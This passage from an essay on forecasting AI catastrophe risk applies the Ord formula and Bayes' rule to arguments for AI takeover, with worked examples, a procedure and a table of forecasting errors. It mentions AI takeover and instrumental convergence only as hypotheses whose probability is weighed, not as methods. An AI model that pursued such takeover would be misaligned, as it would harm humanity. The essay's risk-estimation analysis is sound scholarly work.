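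*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano himself had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A theory can imply a probability that small, but nobody can be that confident in the theory. Still, he had a point about the rest of the calculation, because a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make it likely that a black hole will destroy the planet. Most flaws would leave the conclusion true. Ord and his colleagues admitted that they had very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the proof were flawed, yet their case against relying on the report depended on that probability. The collider has since run for years without harm, as both sides expected.

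#### The formula applied to AI

Allowing for mistakes could only raise the collider physicists' tiny estimate, but it lowers the much higher estimate that a mechanistic argument for AI catastrophe usually gives. Suppose that someone who assumed the argument was sound would put the risk at 35%. "Sound" here means that the argument describes the situation correctly and leaves out nothing important, not that catastrophe is certain. If the argument is unsound, the outcome record's 1% is a natural estimate of the remaining risk.

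A reader who gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound gets

0.35 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 11.2%.

A reader who gives it a 5% chance gets

0.35 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 2.7%.

Considering possible mistakes in the theory, the model and the calculation separately can help someone choose between 30% and 5%. For example, they might think there is a 60% chance that the theory of instrumental convergence is good enough and, if it is, a 50% chance that a list of premises like Carlsmith's applies it correctly. The arithmetic is too simple to add much doubt, so the argument has about a 30% chance of being sound. The record of past warnings is a check on that figure, because it includes other arguments whose mistakes nobody could find at the time.

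Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can use a model to estimate how likely that model is to be wrong, or how large the danger is if it is. They are right, and a count of past arguments is only a partial substitute, because nobody has made a good count. But *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who must choose have to use rough, contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. Its example is the Challenger launch, where engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

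The least noticed number in the formula is the risk if the argument is unsound. Sceptics who refute one account of AI takeover sometimes talk as if this risk were zero, though AI could still cause a catastrophe in some other way. A reader who gives the argument a 5% chance of being sound, but thinks other dangers from AI add up to 10%, gets an overall risk of 11.3%. The reader who gave the argument a 30% chance got almost the same result for very different reasons.

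#### Checking one method against the other

Bayes' rule and the Ord formula should give similar answers, since both start from the same 1% and the same argument. The table shows what the Bayesian calculation must assume to match the two results above.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Probability of catastrophe | Matching chance of such an argument if AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 0.07 |
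| 0.05 | 2.7% | 0.33 |

Someone who gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound, but thinks a third of safe technologies would attract an equally good one, is inconsistent and should revise one of the two figures. Applying the formulas one after the other would count the track record twice, because the 11.2% already reflects the possibility that this warning is like the ones that failed and shouldn't be lowered again because most warnings fail.

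### A procedure

1. Write down the outcome and the deadline. An estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity can't stand in for an estimate of extinction.
2. Choose a few reference classes before looking up how their cases turned out. Start from either the outcome record or the warning record, and turn the result into odds.
3. List what the prior leaves out. After starting from the warning record, this is only what sets the present warning apart from the others.
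4. Estimate how likely the argument would be to exist, and to survive criticism, if a catastrophe were coming and if AI were safe. Use failed warnings from the same reference class for the second figure. Multiply the odds by the ratio.
5. Update on each step that people have observed, using what the theory predicted in advance. Where two pieces of evidence overlap, work out the answer both with and without the overlap.
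6. Estimate the risk again with the Ord formula. If the two answers are far apart, find the assumptions that conflict.
7. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest figures that seem defensible, and report the range. In the example, changing one number moved the answer from 1.1% to 15%, so decimal places would be misleading.
8. Only then compare the result with other people's estimates, and ask what evidence they have that the calculation left out.

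| Common error | How to notice it |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the probability instead of the odds | A large enough factor would push the answer above 100% |
| Counting the same record twice | The reasons for two different adjustments mention the same past cases |
| Mixing reference classes | The prior counts technologies, but the likelihood ratio counts warnings |
| Treating a refuted argument as proof of safety | The estimate falls to zero when one account of the catastrophe fails |
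| Choosing weights to reach a comfortable answer | The result matches what the forecaster believed beforehand, whatever the other inputs |
| Fitting the theory to the result | Nobody can point to a dated prediction |
| Overreacting to a recent incident | The estimate jumps after an event that the forecaster had already expected |
| Letting evidence count in only one direction | The forecaster can't name a result that would move the estimate the other way |
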